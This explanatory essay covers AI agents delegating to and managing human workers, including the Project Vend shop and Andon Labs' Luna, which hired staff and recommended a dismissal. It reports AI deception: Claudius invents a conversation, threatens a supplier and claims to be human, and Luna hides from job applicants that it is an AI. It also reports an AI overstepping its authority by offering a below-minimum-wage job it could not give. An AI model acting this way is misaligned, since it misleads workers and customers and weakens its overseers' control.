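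This is decent evidence that an AI can lead a short task and ask a person for the right things. It is weaker evidence about management, because the participants were clients as well as workers. The AI was helping them with their own trip or story, so they had good reason to answer its questions, whereas an employee is usually working toward someone else's goal. The record of consent covers data and decisions, but a workplace would also need it to cover which tasks a person will accept, when they are willing to work, and how they can change their mind.

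### Requirements for any delegator

Tomašev and colleagues, whose framework covers both human and AI delegators, set out a fuller list of what good delegation needs. They have five requirements:

- **Dynamic assessment.** The delegator keeps track of what each worker can do now, given their current load. In the medical practice, this means knowing that Priya is at the front desk.
- **Adaptive execution.** The delegator can change the plan or the worker partway through a task.
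- **Structural transparency.** Records show who did what, so that people can tell incompetence from malice and hold the right party responsible.
- **Scalable market coordination.** Delegators can find suitable workers among a very large number, for example by inviting bids.
- **Systemic resilience.** Limited permissions, clear roles and a variety of workers keep one failure from spreading.

Under a proposed rule called "contract-first decomposition", a delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and should otherwise keep splitting it until each piece can be verified. The contract should protect the worker as well as the delegator, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change. The two sides should also agree on monitoring before the work begins.

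If a task goes wrong, an agent's response should depend on whether anyone can undo the damage. It may reassign a failed draft on its own, but if the failure is serious and irreversible, it should stop or refer the matter to a person.

Tomašev and colleagues mainly criticize present AI-to-human delegation for ignoring workers' welfare and long-term harm to society. They want an AI manager to understand the people it directs and their relationships, and to avoid micromanaging them. If every request goes through software, colleagues may lose touch, so the AI should sometimes give work to a group instead of an individual. It should also give people some tasks that it could do more cheaply itself. Otherwise they lose the skills they need when the AI fails, even though they remain responsible for the result.

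The advice on welfare is sensible, but it fits badly with contract-first decomposition. A manager can't split "keep the team on good terms" into pieces that each have a precise test. An AI that delegates only checkable work would have to leave much of management to someone else, and one that invents a test, such as counting friendly messages, may raise the count without improving how the team gets on. Tomašev and colleagues propose the framework but don't test it on a team.

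### Choosing between an AI worker and a person who enjoys the task

In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), 800 people in the US and 21 language models played a manager who assigns projects to either an AI system or a human employee. For each project, the manager saw how much more or less accurate the human would be than the AI, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

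Collins and colleagues modelled the choices as

probability of choosing the human = σ(*a* + *bD* + *cJ*),

where *D* is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, *J* is the human's enjoyment, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant *a* captures any general preference for one kind of worker. The ratio *b*/*c* is an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy.

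For the 200 people who were not told how important a project was, the rate was 3.46. So if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work to make up for it (leaving *a* aside). People cared more about sparing workers an unpleasant task than about giving them a pleasant one.

The other 600 people also saw whether each project had low, medium or high stakes. To offset the same 10-point accuracy advantage, the human now needed about 30 points of enjoyment at low stakes, 40 at medium and 61 at high.

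Most of the models also gave enjoyment some weight, but the amount varied. When the stakes were unspecified, 13 of the 21 models traded off accuracy and enjoyment at rates significantly different from people's. Eight of these gave accuracy more weight than people did, and five gave it less.

The stakes also changed the models' choices much more than people's. When the stakes were low, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but when the stakes were high, 19 gave it less. From low to high stakes, the exchange rate rose by about 3 points for people and by a median of 18 for the models. At high stakes, five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose the more accurate worker every time accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

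An executive who marks every project "high stakes" would reduce a human manager's concern for whether staff enjoy their work by about half, but could eliminate some AI managers' concern altogether. Changing AI vendors could have a similar effect, even if nobody at the firm had thought about how much staff should enjoy their work. This resembles Park's finding that training can tilt a model's business advice in ways a customer can't easily undo.

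The choices were imaginary, though, and the participants weren't recruited as managers. Everyone received the worker's accuracy and enjoyment as exact numbers, which a real manager would have to guess. Each project also went to a different, randomly chosen employee, so no one could get fed up with repeated dull assignments.

### What simulated workers leave out

Tests like MA-Gym use language models to play people, and two studies of simulated customers suggest that the models do this imperfectly. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 real people play the customers in a standard test of customer-service agents, and compared their behaviour with that of 31 models in the same role. The models were too cooperative. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly where a person might have complained, and agents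 succeeded more often with them than with people. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that tests with simulated customers overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

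Both studies involved short conversations with customers, who can leave once they have their refund. Employees have to come back the next day, and they remember how a manager treated them. Over several months they may learn which of the manager's measurements they can safely ignore, or stop reporting problems because reporting them changes nothing. In MA-Gym, workers join and leave during a project, but at times set in advance, so an analyst who leaves at step 45 would have left under any manager.

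This omission could reverse a result. Suppose an AI manager's schedules save a team four hours a week, and replacing an employee costs as much as 400 hours of work. One extra resignation would then cancel 100 weeks of savings. A 15-minute experiment would record only the savings, and so would the six weeks at the digital agency if nobody quit. To find out whether people stay, researchers need workplaces where AI directs the same employees for months. A few AI-run shops have begun to operate this way.

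## AI agents that hire and direct shop staff

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that lets AI agents run real businesses and studies how they fail, has set up the best-known AI-run shops. In spring 2025 one of its agents was selling snacks from an office refrigerator, and a year later another was hiring shop assistants. The company benefits when an agent appears to have made a decision by itself, because its aim, according to Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, is autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop". But it has also published many of its agents' mistakes.

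### A shop in a refrigerator

The first trial was Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the agent that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. It could not stock shelves, so it sent requests to Andon Labs, whose employees came to the office to do the work and so were already, in a very small way, following an AI's instructions.

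Claudius lost money. After an Anthropic employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted them prices without checking what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. One employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

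It also mishandled the people who did its physical work. On March 31, 2025, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. By the next morning it was claiming to be a human who would deliver products wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never worked out what caused this. Andon Labs could treat it as an interesting result, but an employee whose manager acts on invented conversations could lose shifts or a job.

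Even so, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because better tools and models could fix many of the failures. It added that firms would not need a perfect AI manager, only one that matched human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

### New tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had records of its customers and orders, a stock list showing what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a tool for setting reminders. It could also ask customers to pay before it ordered anything. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

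The shop did much better. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Claudius expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. It's hard to tell which change helped most, because Anthropic made several at once and kept adjusting them. Anthropic gives a lot of credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

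Anthropic also put a second agent, called Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius as chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to Cash and get approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Anthropic wrote that the business may have started making money despite Cash's management.

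Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer but approved about eight times as many, an override rate of roughly 11%. The more basic problem was that both agents ran on the same underlying model. Aghion and Tirole's calculation assumes that the boss's chance of being informed is independent of the subordinate's, so that one can catch what the other misses, but Claudius and Cash tended to miss the same things. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, until a member of staff told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. They also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

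Another new agent, Clothius, was more useful. It designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, many of which sold at a profit, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic thinks the clear division between their jobs helped. A firm may therefore improve an AI worker's results more by adding a second agent with different tools than by adding an AI manager that has the same weaknesses.

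These agents were still easy to manipulate. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test one, they persuaded it to give away its machine's entire stock. Claudius also tried to hire someone who had reported shoplifting, offering a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another member of staff pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone, Claudius replied that hiring would need the chief executive's approval anyway.

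### Luna's job interviews

Less than four months after Anthropic published that story, Andon Labs let an agent actually hire people. Andon Market opened on April 1, 2026, in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, then gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) compared its role to a chief executive's.

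Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience.

Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that opening a job advertisement with this would confuse candidates and probably put off good ones before they had read about the job. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon Labs' launch post, Luna kept quiet when it judged that the truth would hurt its chances of hiring. Human recruiters also leave out a job's drawbacks, but an applicant deciding after one short phone call would want to know that the boss is an AI. Nobody had to program Luna to be deceptive for this to happen, because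 it expected candour to make the vacancy harder to fill.

Andon Labs, not the AI agent, legally employs the people the agent chose, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying at the launch that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone" and then adding "For now."

### Directing a shop through cameras and messages

Luna monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's site, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, mostly without human input. It said it asked "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. Luna was answering sceptics, one of whom had asked for logs that separated its decisions from people's. An agent's own description of its independence is weak evidence, but other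 accounts agree that Luna arranged the shifts and ordered the stock.

The AI agent Luna was not very good at hiring or directing shop staff. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask if somebody could come in. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It also picked a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, apparently because the country was near the top of an alphabetical menu.

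The camera images caused a smaller but more persistent problem. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report in *IEEE Spectrum*, in which a clerk called Felix described working for Luna. In photos of the floor, Luna kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. A human manager would have gone to look after the first mistake. Luna also sometimes told Felix to check something in the back room, and he ignored the instruction when following it would have left the shop floor unattended. In such cases the instruction was closer to advice, because Felix could see the shop and decided whether to comply.

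Luna had much firmer control over the till. Customers had to pick up a telephone and buy from Luna, even when a clerk was standing in front of them. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop could not sell them anything because nobody had authorised staff to take payments. The doctors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna about payment links that did not work. The two mugs they bought were broken when they arrived.

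Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Fortune reports that the café drew the attention of Sweden's labour protection authorities, which are among the strictest in Europe, and passed their inspection. This suggests that a workplace with an AI manager can meet demanding official standards, but it doesn't show how much of the result was due to Mona and how much to the people at Andon Labs who support it.

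### How the dismissal happened

On August 14, 2026, Andon Labs announced in a blog post that Luna had decided to fire a member of staff. As far as the company knew, no AI boss had fired a human employee before. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported the case in *Time* the same day. The post and the news reports that drew on it give roughly this sequence:

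1. Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. One employee then came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna formally recorded six of these late arrivals and let the other eleven pass.
3. The handbook "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it, and Luna went on forgiving the employee.
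4. Someone at Andon Labs stepped in. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the request, which was to run "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit".
5. Luna found the handbook, noticed the pattern, and recommended a formal warning.
6. Andon Labs staff told Luna that they had already had serious talks with the employee in person, without success. Luna then changed its recommendation to dismissal.
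7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had advised that the news should come in a conversation, which meant that a human had to deliver it.

The fifth and sixth steps come from 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Time* report. Many of the English-language stories leave out these steps between the forgotten handbook and the dismissal, which makes Luna look more decisive than it was.

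*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other complaints besides lateness. The employee asked to buy snacks on the company card, and Luna agreed but then withdrew its approval. The employee bought them anyway. On another day, the employee said they were going to a different shop, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after Andon Market.

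After the shop dismissed an employee over attendance, Luna quickly recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had already missed one interview.

Luna should have acted much earlier under its own rules, which called for a written warning after three late arrivals within 30 days that Luna had not excused. Someone who is late for 17 of 23 shifts will, on average, be late for the third time after about four shifts. Even the six late arrivals that Luna recorded were enough for a warning if three of them met those conditions. Luna had most of the facts it needed and still had the handbook in its saved notes, but nothing prompted it to check the handbook when the employee was late again.

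The warehouse software of 2018 would not have missed this, because it only compared a number with a threshold. Luna could write the policy, make allowances for a bad morning, and consider that earlier conversations had failed. But it didn't reliably apply a rule that a few lines of ordinary code could have enforced. An employer could easily combine the two by having a simple program count late arrivals and an agent decide what to do about them. Anthropic had similarly found that Claudius improved when it had to follow a procedure.

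### Where the accounts conflict

Reports disagree about which model Luna was using. The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 is more likely, because The Star's story quotes Andon Labs' post at length and TechFeed's, which comes from a separate report, agrees. Andon Labs may have upgraded Luna after the shop opened, which would explain why both names appear. Reports also disagree about the date of the dismissal. The *Time* story, as 凤凰网 relays it, puts it in July, but KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* puts it in August, perhaps because the news came out then.

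The more important conflict is over whether the employee had been warned. The Next Web writes that Luna had given the employee progressive warnings and extra training for months before taking any contractual action. According to a picture caption in Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, the decision followed a formal warning. But other employees said Luna had told staff not to worry too much about being late, and when it finally reviewed the case, it first recommended a formal warning. The accounts are easiest to reconcile if Luna had sent informal reminders, Andon Labs had held the serious talks, and nobody had issued the written warning that the handbook required. Or Luna may have issued one and forgotten that as well.

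If there was no written warning, Luna skipped a step in its own policy, and the people reviewing its decision allowed it. An employee whose boss has repeatedly said that lateness doesn't matter could reasonably be surprised to lose the job over it. Andon Labs' staff may have told the employee in person that it did matter, in which case they handled the part of the process most important for treating the employee fairly.

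### What other models decided

Andon Labs also replayed the case with other models. The Star reports that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. The company had not been sure beforehand that current models would fire anyone.

This shows that Luna's final answer was not a quirk of one model, but not that the other models would have managed the employee better. Luna's main failure was to leave the problem unaddressed for weeks. The replay gave the models the handbook and the attendance record, so it didn't test whether they would have checked these unprompted. The case was also easy, since few shop managers would keep somebody who was late three-quarters of the time. A more informative test would include employees who should keep their jobs, such as someone with the same attendance record and a sick child, to distinguish a model with sound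 judgment from one that always recommends dismissal.

Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said the experiment had not shown that an AI boss would be more ruthless toward staff than a human one, who "would probably fire them much sooner". But he warned that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people might not want to live with the result if such models could fire them.

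The history of these shops gives his worry some support. Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave away so much because its training to be helpful made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. Luna's "no worries" to a late employee looks like the same habit. If so, training agents to stop giving customers unwise discounts may also make the agents less forgiving toward staff, even if nobody intends it. A firm could try to prevent this by giving an agent separate instructions for customers and employees, but nobody has tested that in a shop.

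### Who was the manager?

The answer differs from one decision to the next:

| Decision | Who started it | Who could override it | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing staff | Luna, once told to open a shop | Andon Labs | Andon Labs, as the legal employer |
| Rotas and daily tasks | Luna | Andon Labs, and sometimes the clerk | Andon Labs |
| The dismissal | A person at Andon Labs | Andon Labs, which reviewed it | Andon Labs |

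Luna was arguably already managing people. It wrote the job advertisements, judged the applicants, set the shifts, told clerks what to do and handled their requests for time off. According to Ynetnews, Andon Labs said that people intervene only if a decision is illegal or unethical. That puts most of Luna's daily work at level 6 or above on the ten-level scale of automation, where the computer acts unless somebody objects. The prompt Luna received before the dismissal doesn't necessarily mean that it wasn't managing, since human managers get prompts too. If a regional director asked a shop manager to reread the attendance policy and consider whether an employee was right for the job, and the manager then dismissed the employee, most people would still say that the manager had made the decision.

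The opposite reading is that people at Andon Labs managed the employee through Luna. LobsterBlog argues that Luna agreed to the dismissal only after a person had made clear they wanted it. This claim goes further than the other accounts, in which staff told Luna about failed talks but did not tell it what to conclude. But anyone asked whether an employee is "really the right fit", and then told that a warning would be pointless, can guess what the boss wants. Language models that aim to please are especially likely to go along with such a hint. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Andon Labs acknowledging that Luna "needed a nudge from us". A co-worker of the dismissed employee told the site that Luna was "a damn near non-entity".

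The second reading fits the dismissal better. A person raised the question, and people supplied the information that turned a warning into a dismissal, then approved the dismissal and carried it out. This is at most level 5, where the computer acts only with approval, so Luna was an adviser in this decision. If the staff had said nothing at the sixth step, the employee would probably have received a warning. For hiring and scheduling, though, the first reading is right. The Next Web overstates the human role when it writes that every important decision at the shop has followed a human prompt, unless the instruction to open a shop counts as a prompt for everything that came after it.

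A log of only final recommendations and human approvals would show an override rate of zero, because Luna recommended dismissal and people agreed. The log would omit that they had turned down its first recommendation by answering it with new information. Anyone auditing an AI manager therefore needs the earlier drafts and the conversation around them.

Andon Labs was accountable throughout. It was the employer, it reviewed the decision, and Petersson said it would have stepped in over anything illegal or unethical. It also had time to review carefully, with only a handful of employees and a research interest in every one of Luna's decisions. An ordinary company that used one agent in each of five hundred shops could formally require the same review, but its reviewers would have too little time to do it well, like the overstretched boss in Aghion and Tirole's model.

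### A shop that has not made a profit

Luna's only goal was profit, and the shop has not made any. Its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in about five months. An SFGate reporter who visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September found a balance of around $60,000 and no other customers, in an area with plenty of foot traffic. At the average rate of the first five months, about $7,800 a month, the money would run out in spring 2027, two years before the lease ends. That could be too pessimistic, because a new shop has to pay for its fittings and first stock at the start. The shop was apparently still open by late 2026, since KQED's producer visited it, talked to the staff about the aftermath of the dismissal, and interviewed Luna.

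Andon Labs says it never expected the shop to make a profit, and a loss doesn't prove that Luna manages people badly. Petersson thinks lenient management and poor business judgment may both have contributed to the loss. When someone working alone arrives late, the shop stays closed, but punctual staff could not have done much to sell stock that the SFGate reporter compared to joke Christmas presents. The shop's revenue was also far below the cost of running the AI. Anthropic had expected firms to adopt AI managers that were cheaper than people for similar work, and Luna was not yet close to meeting that condition.

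The experiment shows how quickly owners can give AI agents more authority over people if they want to. In March 2025, Claudius was asking people to restock a refrigerator. About a year later, Luna was interviewing job applicants, and a few months after that it was recommending that someone lose their job. The models improved over that period, but Andon Labs didn't wait for them to become reliable. It could accept the losses because it wanted to see what would go wrong.

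Other owners may soon be able to try the same thing. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, the platform its own businesses run on. Pion gives agents access to email, phones, banking and a web browser so that they can run a company. It began as a research preview with a waiting list. Petersson, who expects AIs to become employers of people, wants many more experiments than his company could run alone. Other owners' businesses would not necessarily have Andon Labs' staff to check whether the agent has read its own handbook.

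## How people respond to an AI manager

Too few people have worked for Luna to show how workers in general would respond to an AI manager. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and short paid experiments, and their results often conflict.

### Disapproval in a survey, indifference in an experiment

In *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) surveyed 488 people in the UK and found that 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Only about half as many disapproved of AI assistants (34.5%) or AI co-workers (29.6%), so people seemed to object more to AI having authority than to working alongside it.

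The survey also asked about possible reasons for accepting or rejecting AI managers, and the researchers calculated how strongly each one correlated with acceptance, on a scale from −1 to 1. People who agreed that AI managers "would deprive my autonomy" (−0.46) or "would leave me with no channel to appeal" (−0.43) tended to be less accepting. Believing that AI managers would be competent correlated much more weakly with acceptance (0.15). This suggests that better models alone would not persuade many people, though correlations can't establish what would change anyone's mind.

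For the experiment, Dong and colleagues hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker filled in a 100-question personality test, which took about 15 minutes. The workers knew that a manager would judge whether they had taken the test seriously and award a $1.30 bonus if they had. The researchers told each worker, at random, that this manager was either a researcher or an algorithm. The next day, 363 of the workers came back for the verdict, which was deliberately wrong for half of them.

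| | Algorithm as manager | Human as manager |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test seriously | 63.9% | 64.3% |
| Came back the next day | 73.7% | 70.2% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in motivation, in how fair they thought the process was, or in their willingness to do a similar task under the same kind of manager. Workers who had made an effort and lost the bonus felt unfairly treated, but they felt no worse when an algorithm had made the mistake.

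The "AI manager" in this experiment was a short script, not a language model. It made one yes-or-no decision using three statistical rules, and the human manager applied the same rules. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) presents the experiment as evidence of how workers respond to generative AI managers, but it tested whether people behave differently when they think an algorithm is judging them. The groups were also small enough that the true difference in performance could be about eight percentage points in either direction.

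The survey and the experiment also involved different people, so the results don't show anyone acting against their stated views. The survey covered the general public in the UK, while the experiment used Mechanical Turk workers, who mostly live in the United States and already take their tasks from a website. Someone could also oppose giving AI a manager's job and, without contradicting themselves, not mind an algorithm deciding on a $1.30 bonus.

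Dong and colleagues give several reasons why surveys may still exaggerate resistance to AI managers. People tend to underestimate how well they will adapt to a change. Most have never had an AI manager, so they rely on press coverage, which is largely negative. They may also answer an easier question than the one in the survey, such as whether they would like to switch today. In research on job interviews, for example, people expected an AI interviewer to be less fair than a human one, but in a separate study people who had been through simulated interviews rated the two about equally.

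Studies of people who already work under AI are biased toward favorable responses, because workers who hated it may have left and those who remain may be afraid to complain.

### Lower pay without a greater sense of unfairness

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a more realistic job inside Minecraft, a video game in which players mine materials and build things. The 382 workers already played the game, so they had some idea of how good they were. Each made three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe while the manager's character watched. After each attempt, the manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker earned 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively.

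The researchers compared four kinds of manager. One was an AI system that followed rules people had defined, based on how quickly a worker progressed toward the pickaxe. Another was an AI system that had learned from people's ratings of gameplay videos.

| Manager | Workers rated "advanced" | Average pay per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled human player | 46% | 29 cents |
| Skilled human player with AI advice | 31% | 26 cents |
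| AI following rules | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 1% | 11 cents |

The rule-following AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, yet its workers thought their treatment was just as fair and stayed just as motivated. The AI trained on videos paid about 60% less, and its workers' fairness ratings and motivation both fell.

Under human managers, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their opinion of themselves. It depended less on this under the rule-following AI. The researchers suggest that people take a low score less personally when it comes from a machine, and warn that employers could use this for "silent exploitation". When a human gave the rating after seeing the AI's advice, workers reacted much as they did to other human managers.

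The warning is reasonable, but the workers didn't know about the 40% pay gap. Each saw only one manager and could not talk to other workers, so someone earning 18 cents couldn't tell that others were getting 29. A team whose human boss had just been replaced by an AI would notice the difference on its next payslip. The rule-following AI also wasn't significantly more likely than the human managers to rate people below their own estimate of themselves. It was much less likely to rate them above that estimate, but people may not mind missing out on a higher rating than they expected.

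### Lower status

Even well-paid workers may dislike what having an AI boss implies about their status, meaning how much other people respect or admire them. *Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments on this. In the first, full-time US workers answered four similar questions, including whether their position would "give you high status in the eyes of others" if an algorithm replaced their boss. The next three experiments used other jobs and slightly different questions. The table gives average answers on a seven-point scale. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

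| Job | Participants | Status with human manager | Status with algorithm | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their current job | 229 | 5.14 | 4.67 | 0.35 |
| A remote data job | 203 | 4.69 | 4.21 | 0.45 |
| An imagined job rating social media posts | 203 | 4.21 | 3.92 | 0.28 |
| A new remote job, for themselves or a colleague | 802 | 4.09 | 3.69 | About 0.3 |

The effect is modest but consistent, although the third result narrowly missed statistical significance. Jago and colleagues think it arises because people assume software can manage only simple work, so a job managed by an algorithm seems simple and therefore low in status. Participants did rate such jobs as less complex, but the researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out the reverse, that the jobs seem simple because they have low status.

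The fifth experiment tested whether experience with an algorithmic manager removes the effect. The researchers asked 202 people to think up a name for a coffee shop. OpenAI's GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, commented on each person's first idea, then scored a second one for a possible $1 bonus. GPT-3 managed everyone, but the researchers told half of them that their manager was a person. Compared with that half, those who knew it was an algorithm expected the company to see them as lower in status, and this difference did not shrink after they had been managed.

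Because the management was the same for both groups, the difference must have come from what people believed about it. But two rounds of feedback are very little experience, and the experiment took place before ChatGPT. Many people have since seen language models do complicated work, so they may no longer assume that an AI manager means a simple job.

Status could still be slow to recover, because it depends on what other people think. An employee may be satisfied with an AI manager and still not want to tell friends about having one. The Mechanical Turk experiment could not have detected this, since its workers were anonymous and had no colleagues. If AI systems began to direct surgeons or senior scientists, the association between AI management and simple work would probably weaken.

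Expecting lower status didn't put people off looking at the jobs. In their second experiment, Jago and colleagues let participants choose whether to look at real advertisements for jobs with a human manager or for jobs managed by an algorithm, and 51% chose the algorithm. Some may just have been curious, and they could look at an advertisement without committing to anything. Still, the experiment shows a gap between attitude and behaviour in the same group of people, which the UK survey and the Mechanical Turk experiment could not show. It also gives some reason to doubt Luna's view that mentioning AI in a job advertisement would scare off good applicants.

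An AI manager may have particular trouble when someone needs sympathy. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite research on an "empathy penalty", in which people found the same supportive message less empathetic when they thought AI had written it. So an AI manager could reply to a bereaved employee's request for leave with the right words and still seem cold.

### People judge the manager by what they get

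*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,505 people met an AI manager that varied in gender and apparent competence. Participants worked together online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. The researchers told them that the AI would choose the best player for a £0.50 bonus, but chose the winner themselves at random.

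In the first experiment, 1,157 participants read a description of the manager as female, male or neither, and as either a confident problem-solver or a hesitant one. The manager's gender made no significant difference. Whether participants won the bonus mattered most, explaining roughly 5% to 8% of the variation in how they rated the manager's fairness, competence, leadership and other qualities. The description of its competence explained at most 1.4%, though it mattered somewhat more to participants who hadn't won the bonus.

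The second experiment replaced the descriptions with computer-generated faces. Participants now rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, particularly after winning. A company could therefore make its AI manager more popular by changing its face, without improving its decisions.

People who seem to be reacting to AI may therefore be reacting largely to the decision. Fairness ratings on Mechanical Turk also depended far more on the verdict than on who gave it. The lower pay in Minecraft did less damage under the rule-following AI, perhaps because those workers had no visible winner to compare themselves with. Staff will probably like an AI manager that gives them the shifts they ask for and resent one that their employer uses to cut their hours.

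### When people can argue back

None of these experiments let workers appeal or organise. Wikipedia's editors could do both when the site introduced ClueBot, a program that removes vandalism. Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss* (2026) describes a January 2026 study in *MIS Quarterly*, in which Jason Thatcher and colleagues analysed several weeks of the community's public debate in 2010 over whether to approve the program. ClueBot was catching about 70% of vandalism at the time, but it also overruled some human contributors.

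The editors couldn't change ClueBot themselves, but they could complain to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do, and the committee could raise those complaints with the developers. As a result, the developers refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and added formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell over time.

One case from 2010 can't establish Leeds School of Business's general lesson that workers push back when bots have authority over them, especially since the editors were volunteers with no pay to lose. By pushing back, the editors got a more accurate bot and a way to appeal, though they did not get rid of the bot. The lack of an appeal was one of the main worries in the UK survey. Employees rarely have such a committee, so their resistance may be less visible, as with the Uber drivers who switched off the app to avoid unwanted requests.

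### What people say they would accept

An AI boss could also be a copy of a human manager. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the term "manager clone agents" for systems that learn from a manager's messages and past decisions and then act on the manager's behalf. They held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers invented stories about offices that used such agents.

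The participants imagined the copies attending meetings, passing on information, doing routine tasks and extending a manager's guidance to more people. Both managers and workers worried about becoming replaceable and about who would be accountable. They also expected less trust and less informal contact, because a worker might not know whether a friendly message came from the manager. They wanted clear limits on what a copy could do, so that trust could develop gradually. These hopes and fears concern an imagined workplace, so they have the same weakness as other forecasts people make of their own feelings.

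People are more comfortable with AI when they stay in charge of it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each person assessed nine of 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than those involving health or professional work. Many were happy for an agent to do most of a task as long as they kept some oversight or the final say. The paper also cites an earlier study of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations, in which workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI.

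In this survey, the agents carried out whole tasks for the person who delegated them, so the answers do not show consent to being managed by AI. Someone who lets an agent book flights can cancel the booking, but may not be able to cancel a shift that an agent has assigned.

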